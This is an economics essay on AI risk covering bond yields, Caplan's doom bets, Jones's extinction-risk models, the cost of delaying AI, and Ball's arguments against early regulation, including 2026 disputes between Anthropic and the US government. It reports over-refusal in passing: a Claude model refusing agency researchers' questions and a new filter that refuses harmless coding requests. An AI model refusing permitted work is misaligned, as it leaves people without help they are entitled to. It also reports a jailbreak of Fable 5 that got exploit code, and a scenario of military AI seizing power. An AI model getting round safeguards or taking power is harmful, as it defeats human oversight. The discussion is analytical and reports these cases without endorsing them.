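The 10-year rate has risen only about 0.8 points since 2022. If AI caused the entire increase, the formula implies that investors could now see about an 8 percent chance of extinction within ten years. Alternatively, they could expect growth to be 0.8 points faster, or about 1.5 points faster if rates respond as weakly as they have in the past. Both growth figures are far below 30 percent, so Chow and colleagues' main conclusion still holds. But an 8 percent chance of extinction would alarm most people, and a war and some government borrowing can move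 rates enough to hide that investors believe in it.

Someone worried about AI can trade on this version of the argument by betting against long-term bonds. The bet pays when other investors become worried or excited about AI, well before AI has changed the world. The 30-year inflation-protected bond that the Treasury first sold in February 2026 had fallen to about 88 percent of its face value by August, before the adjustment for inflation. Anyone who had bet against it made money, but the price probably fell because of Iran rather than AI.

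This may be why Shapira makes a concession here. The relevant chapter of his podcast with Wright is titled "Interest Rates: Where Cowen Has Me." He makes no similar concession in the title of the chapter on stocks. If worried people are right and others are slowly coming to agree with them, bond yields should rise, but stock prices need not.

### Models in which rates don't rise

Some economists doubt the formula. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Trammell had made a related point, which Chow and colleagues accept. If growth consists of new kinds of goods, people may want money as much when they are richer as they do now. Someone who expects doctors to be able to reverse aging in 2045 has good reason to save for the treatment. In that case, the prospect of a boom wouldn't raise interest rates,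 although the prospect of extinction still would.

A reply in the discussion of *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* seems about right. It concedes that nobody can read investors' beliefs about AI directly from interest rates, but argues that most investors would expect extra money to matter less to them after an AI boom. If so, a low rate is still some evidence that they don't expect a boom soon.

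The economist Caleb Maresca has found that AI could either raise or lower interest rates. In a model from early 2025, wealth gives households a strategic advantage once AI arrives, so they accept lower returns on productive capital to build up more of it. Maresca (2025) concluded that beliefs about AI could push interest rates up well before any breakthrough. His newer paper, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), uses a model in which people differ and AI can automate most human labor. In that model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year, the rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero, and the extra return investors demand for holding stocks rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent.

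In Chow and colleagues' framework, a change that makes people richer in some outcomes and poorer in others can lower the safe interest rate, because people care most about money in the outcomes where they are poor. A worker who thinks AI may take her job would want savings that are sure to be there. If enough people feel that way, low interest rates could be a sign that investors do take AI seriously.

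### Caplan's bets

Caplan bets with individuals instead of using market prices. He says betting on the end of the world is easy if the optimist pays first. The pessimist can spend the money while there is still time, and if the world survives, she pays back more than she received.

In January 2017, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless an AI that no human controls has ended the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth on that date. Caplan (2017) noted that he would need a real return of 5.5 percent a year to double his money elsewhere, so for him it was mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that rate.

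The bet is weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs than its fame suggests. In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky wrote that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his, and that he wanted to use Caplan's good luck to save the world. He wrote that the idea "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part," but added that it might mean something that surviving until 2030 had seemed the most he could reasonably ask for.

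In April 2026 Caplan found a second taker, Greg Colbourn (Caplan spells it "Colburn"). Caplan paid him $250 and will get back $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by January 1, 2030. If Caplan wins, he will double his money in about 3.7 years, a real return of about 21 percent a year.

Suppose Caplan could otherwise earn 5 percent a year after inflation, about what global stocks have returned since 1900. His $250 would grow to roughly $300 by 2030. To do as well from the bet, he needs a 60 percent chance of getting his $500, so he should accept if he thinks the probability of doom is below 40 percent. If Colbourn also discounts future money at 5 percent, owing $500 in 2030 is like owing $417 today, so taking $250 for it makes sense only if he thinks he has at least a 40 percent chance of never having to pay.

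Colbourn had made a much larger bet on similar terms two years earlier. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, Vasco Grilo (2024) describes giving €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, in return for €20,000 plus inflation if Colbourn or his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. Grilo did the same calculation, also with a 5 percent return, and found that he needed 60 percent of the money back.

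| Bet | Paid first | Owed if people survive | Real return per year | Break-even chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 to 2030 | $100 | $200 | 5.5% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 to end of 2027 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 21% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 to 2030 | $250 | $500 | 21% | 40% |

Caplan thinks that AI's rapid progress since 2017 should make pessimists even keener to bet with him, but he still wants to double his money, now in less than a third of the time. The 2017 terms could have appealed to someone who saw a 10 percent chance of doom by 2030, but the 2026 terms can't appeal even to Alexander, who puts the chance of doom at 33 percent, and not necessarily by 2030. Caplan remarks that nobody else had tried to make the same bet with him. The lack of takers on the 2017 terms is some evidence that few people were worried about the 2020s, but a lack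 of takers on the newer terms is almost no evidence of that.

Even someone who thinks the world is very likely to end might do better with a bank loan than with the bet. In a comment on Caplan's 2017 post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. Several of Grilo's readers made much the same point to Colbourn. If he could borrow €10,000 and repay €15,000 four years later, he would be better off than under the bet if the world survived, and no worse off if it ended.

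Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no steady income, and that loans against his cryptocurrency cost about 10 percent and might get more expensive. He also said his main motive was to show publicly how serious he was, and that PauseAI could do far more with the money in 2024 than with twice as much in 2028. He put the chance that he would never have to repay Grilo at about 50 percent, but he expected to more than double his investments if the world survived, so he could be wrong about doom and still make money.

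A bet of this kind is even less useful for measuring a small risk. If Caplan and a worried person both used a 5 percent return and agreed that there was no risk, the fair repayment on $250 would be $300. If they agreed on a 5 percent chance of doom by 2030, it would be about $315. To learn whether someone believes the risk is 5 percent, Caplan would have to notice a difference of $15 over nearly four years. A 5 percent chance that the other person forgets, goes broke or refuses to pay would raise the fair repayment by the same amount. Colbourn looked into offering his house as security but heard that courts probably wouldn't enforce the contract.

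But a 5 percent chance that everyone dies by 2030 would justify a great deal of public spending and regulation. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent should turn down Caplan's offer and could still sensibly support strict rules for AI companies.

Caplan also says that people who took doom seriously would be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years. That would follow for someone nearly certain that the end will come soon. For someone who sees a 33 percent chance of doom over 30 years, possibly never repaying is like a discount of about 1.3 percentage points on the interest rate. That might justify a slightly larger mortgage, but the borrower would still have a two-in-three chance of having to pay it off.

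Caplan's bet that world output won't quadruple by 2044 is a better test, though it tests whether AI will change the world dramatically, not whether it will be dangerous. The other party, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gets $5,000 if output quadruples or falls to half its 2024 level, and otherwise Caplan gets $1,000. Karnofsky could therefore win because AI had made everyone rich. He should accept if he thinks the chance of either outcome is above one in six, or somewhat higher if he expects a boom, since $5,000 will mean less to him when everyone is rich. Neither man has to pay first, and Karnofsky can collect in most of the futures where he wins.

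A reader of Caplan's 2017 post described a bet that is more directly about the danger. He said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky would owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody builds an unaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives it.

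## Growth benefits and the cost of delay

These bets don't measure how much harm delay would do. Optimists think it would do a lot, because growth compounds and because sick people die while researchers are still looking for a cure. If they're right, a government that slows AI down harms people whom no one will be able to identify.

Cowen made the general case long before ChatGPT. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018), he compares a well-run economy to Frank Knight's "Crusonia plant", an imaginary crop that grows forever. If growth had been a percentage point lower for the past thousand years, he says, we would all be in extreme poverty now. He also points out that happiness surveys in rich and poor countries leave out the dead, including people who died because nobody had invented the medicine they needed.

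In 2023 he applied the idea to AI in a Bloomberg column, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023). His best guess was that advanced AI would add between a quarter and half a percentage point to annual American growth. Income per person, then close to $80,000, would reach almost $215,000 in 50 years at 2 percent growth, or almost $275,000 at 2.5 percent. He thought the faster growth could also prevent a fiscal crisis and lead to cures for most cancers in 30 years instead of 70 or 80. In May 2026 he was still calling AI "plan A" for avoiding that crisis, according to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026).

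### What a year of delay costs

A one-year delay reduces income by far less than that $60,000 gap. Suppose AI would raise growth from 2 to 2.5 percent, and a government postpones the increase by a year. The economy grows by 2 percent that year and 2.5 percent afterward, so income is about half a percent lower in every later year. After 50 years, it is about $273,600 instead of $275,000. If AI's boost to growth eventually runs out, the delayed economy catches up completely.

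Half a percent of $80,000 is about $400 a year, or $20,000 over 50 years at today's income. The federal government generally values a life at $10 million when it sets safety rules, as Gilson (2026) explains in a Stanford article about the growth economist Charles Jones. By that standard, avoiding a 1 percent chance of one person's death is worth $100,000. A year's delay is therefore worth its cost to an average American if it lowers the chance that AI kills her by more than 0.2 percentage points.

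This leaves out medicine. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI prevented half of those deaths and gave each person saved 10 more years, which is a generous assumption, a year's delay would lose 300 million years of life. Extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the 8 billion people now alive, and it would also prevent future generations from being born.

| Whose lives count | Years of life lost to extinction | Reduction in risk that justifies a year's delay |
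|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 320 billion | 1 in 1,100 |
| 10 billion people at a time for 500 years | 5 trillion | 1 in 17,000 |
| 10 billion people at a time for 50,000 years | 500 trillion | 1 in 1.7 million |

The delay does the same harm in every row, because people born later get the medicine either way. So the more someone cares about future people, the smaller the risk reduction that would persuade her to wait.

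Cowen told Wiblin that we should give the well-being of future people the same weight as our own. He also said his most likely forecast was about 10 billion people lasting for centuries, not 50,000 years, which puts him near the middle row. But Wiblin had asked for an expected value, which can be much larger than the most likely one. A 10 percent chance of lasting 50,000 years would alone add 5,000 years to the average. On Cowen's own ethics, then, almost any real reduction in extinction risk would justify waiting a year, and he can oppose the delay only if he doubts it would make anyone safer.

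### How much risk growth can justify

Jones (2023) asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how large a chance of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth. American Economic Review: Insights published a refereed version, *The AI Dilemma*, in 2024.

Suppose using an advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, and each year of use brings a 1 percent chance that everyone dies. Jones says he made up the risk figure to illustrate the tradeoff. He estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to the average American, or six times the $40,000 she consumes in a year. A 1 percent chance of losing that is as bad as losing 6 percent of her consumption. She gains 10 percent, so she should use the AI. If the risk were 2 percent a year, the loss would be 12 percent, and she should never start.

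As she gets richer, a year of her life becomes worth more relative to what she consumes. She should stop when it's worth ten times her consumption, since the risk then costs as much as the growth brings. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which also appeared in the formula for interest rates. Economists write it as γ. If today's average consumption is 1, the formulas for the value of a year of life are:

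- γ = 1 (log utility): 6 + log c
- γ = 2: 7c − 1
- γ = 3: 6.5c² − 0.5

Both formulas give 6 at today's consumption. The first reaches 10 when consumption is about 55 times today's level, and the second when it is 57 percent above today's level.

| Curvature | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
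| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

A person with log utility would therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction if the annual risk were 1 percent, but no chance of extinction if it were 2 percent. Nobody can measure the annual risk precisely enough to distinguish the two cases, so a government can't use the model to decide whether to go ahead.

Money is a poor reason for rich people to risk their lives. With a utility curvature of 2, infinite consumption would make a year of life only about 17 percent better than it is for an average American now. Jones (2025) remarks in slides from November that we need more years to enjoy the living standards we already have, not a fourth flat-screen TV.

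Poorer people have more to gain. By the same formula, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times her consumption, while someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 times hers. At a 1 percent annual risk, the poorer person should want to continue and the richer one should want to stop at once. The founders of AI companies are very rich but haven't stopped, and Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs mind risk less than other people do. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also warns that a few people with exceptionally low risk aversion may make the decision for everyone.

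### Longer lives

Jones gets a very different answer when he assumes that AI also improves medicine. In his second model, people face the risk of extinction once, when they adopt the AI, and enjoy its benefits afterward. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth taking.

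| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Most of the change comes from longer lives, as a calculation that ignores money shows. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year, on top of the 1 percent chance of dying. A life is then worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. Someone offered 67 years in place of 50 should accept up to a 25 percent chance of dying immediately. The slides present the tradeoff as one between causes of death ("Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I."), and extra years of life don't lose value the way extra televisions do.

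This is a better argument for optimism than any argument about GDP. But it compares using AI now with never using it, and governments could also wait and use it later. Suppose the risk today is 20 percent. Going ahead is worth 0.8 × 67, or about 53 years. Waiting ten years and then going ahead at a 10 percent risk is worth about 58, even allowing for the chance of dying in the meantime. A ten-year wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from 20 percent to below 18.9 percent. But if the risk today is 1 percent, a ten-year wait isn't worthwhile even if it removes the risk.

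Jones agrees that it may be best to delay until nobody can lower the risk any further. A forum post, *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended his model to pauses of different lengths. In August 2025, a correction to the post's code showed that some pause was optimal in cases where the original results had shown none.

Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI reduces mortality. With a curvature of 2 and no medical gains, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction destroys a future that now counts for more. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent, because every later generation also lives longer. That result again assumes that rejecting AI today means rejecting it forever. If people only postpone it, most of those generations still get the longer lives.

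A reader quoted in *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* objected that the paper ignores the real arguments against extinction and so greatly overvalues risky options. Jones partly concedes this. His model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, and he says many people would instinctively be more cautious.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce the risk is justifiable in most of his scenarios, even if he gives no weight to future generations. When he ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8 percent of GDP, according to Gilson. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was negligible or the money wouldn't have helped.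 For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to fight Covid, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent.

Under Cowen's higher growth estimate, a one-year delay costs about half a percent of GDP a year, which is less than Jones thinks the country should spend on safety. The delay could still not be worth the cost if researchers learned nothing from the extra year.

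### Why growth may stay slow

Jones chose 10 percent growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and most economists expect far less. In Faster, Please! in February 2026, Pethokoukis gave several reasons for expecting less. One is slow adoption. Adopting AI also requires early spending that can lower measured output before raising it, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. People may also take some of the gains as leisure, by retiring earlier or working shorter weeks, so that their lives improve more than GDP does. Cowen thinks this has already begun. He told EconTalk (2026) that AI helps workers finish tasks more quickly and that they don't tell their bosses.

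Pethokoukis also cites the Baumol effect, or cost disease. When some things become cheap to make, spending shifts toward things that still take human time, such as health care and teaching. He credits Jones with the related idea that the tightest bottleneck limits the whole system's output. Energy supply, regulatory approval and human decisions could each hold back an economy with very capable AI.

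A hypothetical economy has 100 hours of labor. Each report and each nursing visit takes an hour, and people want equal numbers of both, so the economy produces 50 of each. If AI makes report-writing ten times as fast, the economy can produce about 91 of each, a gain of 82 percent, and nursing takes up 91 of the 100 hours. Even if reports then took no labor at all, output would rise by only another 10 percent.

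Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the whole American economy on this principle and call the slow tasks "weak links". If AI continues past patterns of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If every industry automates as quickly as the computer industry did, growth explodes, but incomes don't become infinite until around 2060. Both results depend on asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks industry had automated in each year. Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement" and describe the numbers as preliminary.

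Jones adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that today's desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet we aren't 100 million times as productive. In one of his illustrations, GDP rises by just 19 percent when AI replaces all cognitive labor. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) expects even that gain to take a few decades. The blog's author discloses being managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay.

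Cowen (2025) similarly says in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* that inefficient and government-subsidized sectors already make up a big share of the economy and won't use AI well any time soon. In the Bloomberg column, he observed that Korea, China and India had brought an enormous amount of human intelligence into the world economy without noticeably raising American growth. That is suggestive, but American growth might have fallen without them. Jones likewise suggests that electricity and computers may have kept growth at 2 percent when it would otherwise have slowed.

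Economists who study AI's effect on growth vary widely in their forecasts for the next decade. Jones and Tonetti report that Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reworked his calculation and got 0.7 points. Cowen's guess lies between the two, though it is for the whole economy's growth rate.

Many people in AI think all of these figures are much too low. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, expects automation to come sooner than Jones does and so forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, says the two camps differ mainly over how seriously to take weak links. Historical evidence supports the economists, but until recently no machine could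 do most cognitive work. Even in Jones and Tonetti's own model, growth explodes once machines take over the last weak links, so the dispute is largely about when that will happen.

Output data can't yet settle whether using AI raises growth. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* estimates that AI investment added 0.4 percentage points to American growth in 2025, while economists at Goldman Sachs argued that equipment imports canceled out the whole contribution. Both estimates measure spending on building AI, which would raise GDP even if the data centers went unused.

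A 2026 talk abstract, MS2Discovery's *AI as an Innovation*, claims that AI is already raising productivity. It attributes half of the 2 percent annual growth in American labor productivity from 2017 to 2024 to software and software research. But software is a much broader category than AI, and most of those years came before ChatGPT, so the figure doesn't show that AI has put the economy on a faster growth path.

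### Slow benefits and short delays

The table below, which again starts from 2 percent growth, shows how much less a short delay costs if AI raises growth only slightly.

| Growth with AI | Income lost in each later year after a one-year delay | Reduction in risk of death that justifies the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.04 points |
| 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 7.3% | 2.9 points |
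| 30% | 21.5% | 8.6 points |

Someone who expects 2.5 percent growth should accept a one-year delay in exchange for about a fifteenth of the safety benefit that someone who expects 10 percent growth would demand. The last two figures are probably too high, because people that rich would miss the money less. So Pethokoukis and Cowen weaken the case against delay whenever they argue that AI will take a long time to show up in GDP.

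A pause in frontier development also needn't stop companies from adopting existing models. Most American businesses don't use AI yet and could spend the year catching up. However, some may be waiting for more reliable models, and a pause would make them wait longer.

Optimists can fairly reply that restrictions don't always end after a year. A rule that permanently cut AI's contribution to annual growth from half a percentage point to a quarter would leave average income in 50 years at about $243,000 instead of $275,000. That is a loss of roughly $32,000 a year, compared with $1,300 from a one-year delay. Compounding is therefore a strong argument against permanent burdens on AI, and against temporary ones that governments are likely to keep renewing.

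Optimists can also argue that GDP does not measure the most important benefits. Conversable Economist suggests that better health could matter more than faster growth, especially if AI research gave people now alive several more decades of healthy life. A year's delay would then lead to many deaths, even if it had little effect on national income.

But medicine has bottlenecks too. Cowen expects AI to produce so many new ideas for treatments that delays in clinical trials may get worse. If promising drugs are already waiting for trials, a one-year pause in building new models might delay cures by only a few months. AI also seems unlikely to bring cures for most cancers forward by 40 years unless trials speed up, and regulators could speed them up whether or not AI companies paused.

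Jones thinks AI's dangers could arrive before its benefits, which would be a reason to regulate it soon even if it changes the economy slowly. The benefits depend on improving nearly every link in the chain, while an attacker needs to break only one. Jones worries that someone could use AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab. In a May 2026 talk with the same title as his essay, he said that spending $100 billion on AI safety would be easy to justify, and suggested taxing the chips that run AI to pay for it.

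## Weak government, concentrated power and rivalry with China

A tax on chips to fund AI safety would help only if the government spent the money well. Many AI-optimist policy writers doubt that it would. Ball shares that doubt even though he expects superintelligence within 20 years and worries about AI-made bioweapons. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, he described a possible future in which most people can earn a living only through care work, religion or sex work, but he still thought most proposals to regulate AI were premature.

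### Ball's lock-in argument

Ball recorded the interview in September 2025, and it came out that December. His main argument is that "regulation invites path dependency." Once a law exists, companies and agencies organize themselves around it, and changing course becomes hard. If lawmakers act before they understand AI, they may get stuck with a bad arrangement. Wiblin, the interviewer, says such a law could address the wrong problem, use the wrong tool or create the wrong institution.

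Ball thinks an AI that decides to attack humanity is the wrong problem to focus on. He considers it unlikely, partly because an AI that wanted power would do better by starting a business than by going to war. He worries more about concentrated wealth, and says it would be a very big problem if OpenAI were worth $50 trillion. Open-source models, which anyone can download and run, might spread that power more widely. A law written to stop rogue AI could make these models harder to release, and so help create the concentration he fears. But he also says open source might turn out to be terrible, and thinks neither he nor lawmakers know whether it will.

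Ball's example of a wrong tool is the compute threshold, a legal trigger based on how much computation a company used to train a model, usually 10^26 operations. He expects such thresholds to become less useful because the technology keeps changing. For instance, companies want AI that can learn new skills on the job. If they achieve this by giving a model a huge working memory, people will still be using the model that the company tested. But if the model rewrites itself as it learns, a test before release would reveal much less about how it behaves a month later.

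A central regulator would be the wrong institution if other groups took it over, which economists call regulatory capture. Ball expects teachers, actors and therapists to use every power the government has to protect their jobs from AI. An office set up to prevent AI-made pandemics could end up deciding whether a school may replace a teacher with AI.

He therefore wants government mostly to react, with exceptions for well-understood threats. Quantum computers will almost certainly be able to break today's encryption, so it makes sense to prepare new encryption now. He would also prepare early for biological and cyber attacks. But he thinks a policy that affects millions of people needs more confidence than a personal investment does, and that being 60 or 70 percent sure of one's picture of the future isn't enough.

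Wiblin replied that a government that waits for a danger to become clear may have no time left to respond. He also argued that AI will never stop changing long enough for anyone to feel certain, and that passing rules early gives officials a chance to learn from them.

How much this reply matters depends on whether lawmakers can fix a bad law. Suppose a law that fits the danger is worth 100, and one that doesn't fit is worth nothing and costs 30, or 10 if somebody replaces it after three years. A law passed now has a 50 percent chance of fitting, while one written or revised in three years has a 90 percent chance. With these invented numbers, the expected values are:

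| | Danger comes within three years | Danger comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Wait three years, then pass a law | 0 | 87 |
| Pass a permanent law now | 35 | 35 |
| Pass a law now, revise it in three years | 45 | 82 |

Acting now is better than waiting if the chance that the danger comes within three years is above about 60 percent when early laws are permanent, or above 10 percent when lawmakers can revise them. So Ball's argument depends much more on how hard laws are to change than on how little anyone knows about AI. He says Colorado passed a "very stupid" AI law and has kept delaying it, which is a clumsy way to govern but suggests that early laws can be changed.

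Waiting can also lock in a bad outcome. Ball finds it persuasive that the switch from hunting and gathering to farming made people shorter and less healthy for a very long time, though he says historians disagree. Landowners gained power over everyone else, and no regulator was responsible. Wiblin suggests that hunter-gatherers might have been better off if they could have coordinated to stop the switch. A $50 trillion AI company would likewise be hard to remove, whether or not a law had helped it grow.

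### Four reasons to distrust the government

Arguments like Ball's combine several claims that could be true or false separately:

- Officials don't know enough about AI to regulate it.
- Interest groups capture agencies.
- Powers that officials claim in an emergency outlast it.
- Central control of AI could itself be a catastrophe.

The American government intervened against Anthropic twice in 2026, and both cases are useful tests.

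Ball's Hyperdimensional essay *Clawed* describes a conflict between Anthropic and the US government that began as a contract dispute. Anthropic had agreed with the Biden administration that the military could use its Claude models for classified work, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill with no human involved. The Trump administration expanded the deal in July 2025 and accepted the same limits. It later demanded permission for all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. On March 3, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), declared the company a supply-chain risk, which let the department bar its contractors from using Claude in military work.

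The department relied on two laws, and courts have ruled differently on the designations it made under them. In August, a federal court in California struck down one designation as illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it.

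The other intervention was shorter. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of partners. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls 18 days later, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

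### Did officials know what they were doing?

The Commerce Department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

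If this account is right, the government shut down a widely used product to prevent something people could easily do with other models. But the account comes from Anthropic, whose product was shut down, and the bypass was real. Anthropic responded by training a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, though the filter also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

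The government did have experts. Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." The government's procedure seems to have been worse than its expertise. Mowshowitz, who is far more worried about AI than Ball is, called the system "fully ad hoc" in *AI #175*, on his blog thezvi.

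Ball got better evidence of low state capacity, meaning a government's weak ability to carry out its decisions, from his time in the White House. He told Wiblin that agencies couldn't spend savings from staff cuts on AI because the money for AI comes from a separate technology budget. Young staffers used chatbots through personal accounts because public-records laws might expose what they typed at work.

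These are reasons to fix budgets and records laws, but they don't show that government should stay out of AI. Ball says in the same interview that government is best suited to handling catastrophic risks, because markets, insurance and liability handle very unlikely disasters badly. If he is right, government has to build the capacity to handle them, but hiring and training take years. Until then, existing officials would have to administer any new rule, which favors simple rules over ones that require fine technical judgment.

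### Who captures whom

Ball's clearest example of interest-group influence is a pair of laws in Nevada and Illinois that allow only humans to provide mental health services. He calls this "ugly interest group politics." Therapists do benefit from a ban on a cheaper competitor, but people might also reasonably worry about chatbots treating the mentally ill, and Ball himself wants companies to do more to prevent AI-assisted suicide among teenagers. The laws alone don't show which motive mattered more. And because legislatures passed them, they aren't evidence that a specialized AI safety agency would come to serve interest groups in the same way.

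In economics, public choice is the study of politics on the assumption that officials and lobbyists pursue their own interests, as people do in markets. Executives of AI companies have interests too. After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic hopes the scale will become a basis for industry-wide rules.

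These companies know more about the subject than almost anyone in government, but they would be helping to write a test that smaller rivals must pass. Amazon's position is especially awkward because its researchers wrote the report that led to the shutdown, and Ball lists Amazon among Anthropic's largest investors.

If AI is left unregulated, these interests remain, and each company decides for itself how much to spend on safety. Companies may capture a rule that government has to enforce, but they already control the promises they make to themselves. Public choice theory is a better argument for rules that are hard to bend, such as a duty to publish test results, than for having no rules.

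### Powers that stay

The government soon lifted its order against Fable 5, which counts against the claim that emergency powers persist, but the order's effects lasted longer. According to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-5.6, and at the government's request released it first to partners the administration had approved. OpenAI warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default," as quoted in NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic promised to give officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security. These arrangements are voluntary, but the companies now know that the government can shut down a model within hours.

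The supply-chain case supports the claim better. Ball wrote that the government had reserved such designations for companies under the influence of foreign adversaries, such as Huawei. The appeals court read the law more broadly. The statute that the California court considered requires the risk to come from an "adversary," but the statute in the Washington case covers "any person," as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The department had also skipped steps required before punishing a supplier, which the court called a harmless error.

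The department's worry had some basis. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and officials feared that people could die if it refused during a military operation. The court accepted that the matter was urgent, since war with Iran began within days of the dispute. The designation was still in force more than eight months later.

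Officials did all this without a new AI statute, using an existing procurement law and existing export controls. Ball's advice to wait makes most sense if a government without an AI law will leave AI companies alone, and in 2026 it didn't. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts. A law establishing such a process could have required the Commerce Department to present its evidence before the shutdown.

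Ball could answer that a licensing law would have given Hegseth's colleagues another way to punish a company they disliked. The appeals court's decision supports this argument, because it shows that legal procedures may not protect a company when the government invokes national security. A good statute would need real penalties for skipping required procedures, and Congress would have to write it knowing that future presidents will use it too.

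### When control is the danger

The argument about concentrated power goes further than ordinary distrust of bureaucrats. Even dictators need soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI could do their jobs, whoever controlled it might no longer need anyone's cooperation. Wiblin raised a version of this with Ball, in which a government hands military decisions to AI to keep up with rivals, and the system that runs the weapons then takes power or keeps someone else in power.

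Ball thinks some plans to prevent rogue AI would make it easier to concentrate power. To ensure that nobody was training a dangerous model, governments would have to track and license the world's computing power as if it were uranium. That would take extensive surveillance and probably some form of global governance. Wiblin answered that someone who puts the risk of rogue AI at 10 percent has milder options, such as research into how models work, transparency rules, and AI systems that monitor other AI systems. Ball agreed that these would be useful. His objection is therefore a strong argument against worldwide licensing, but not against most of the measures a worried but moderate person would ask for.

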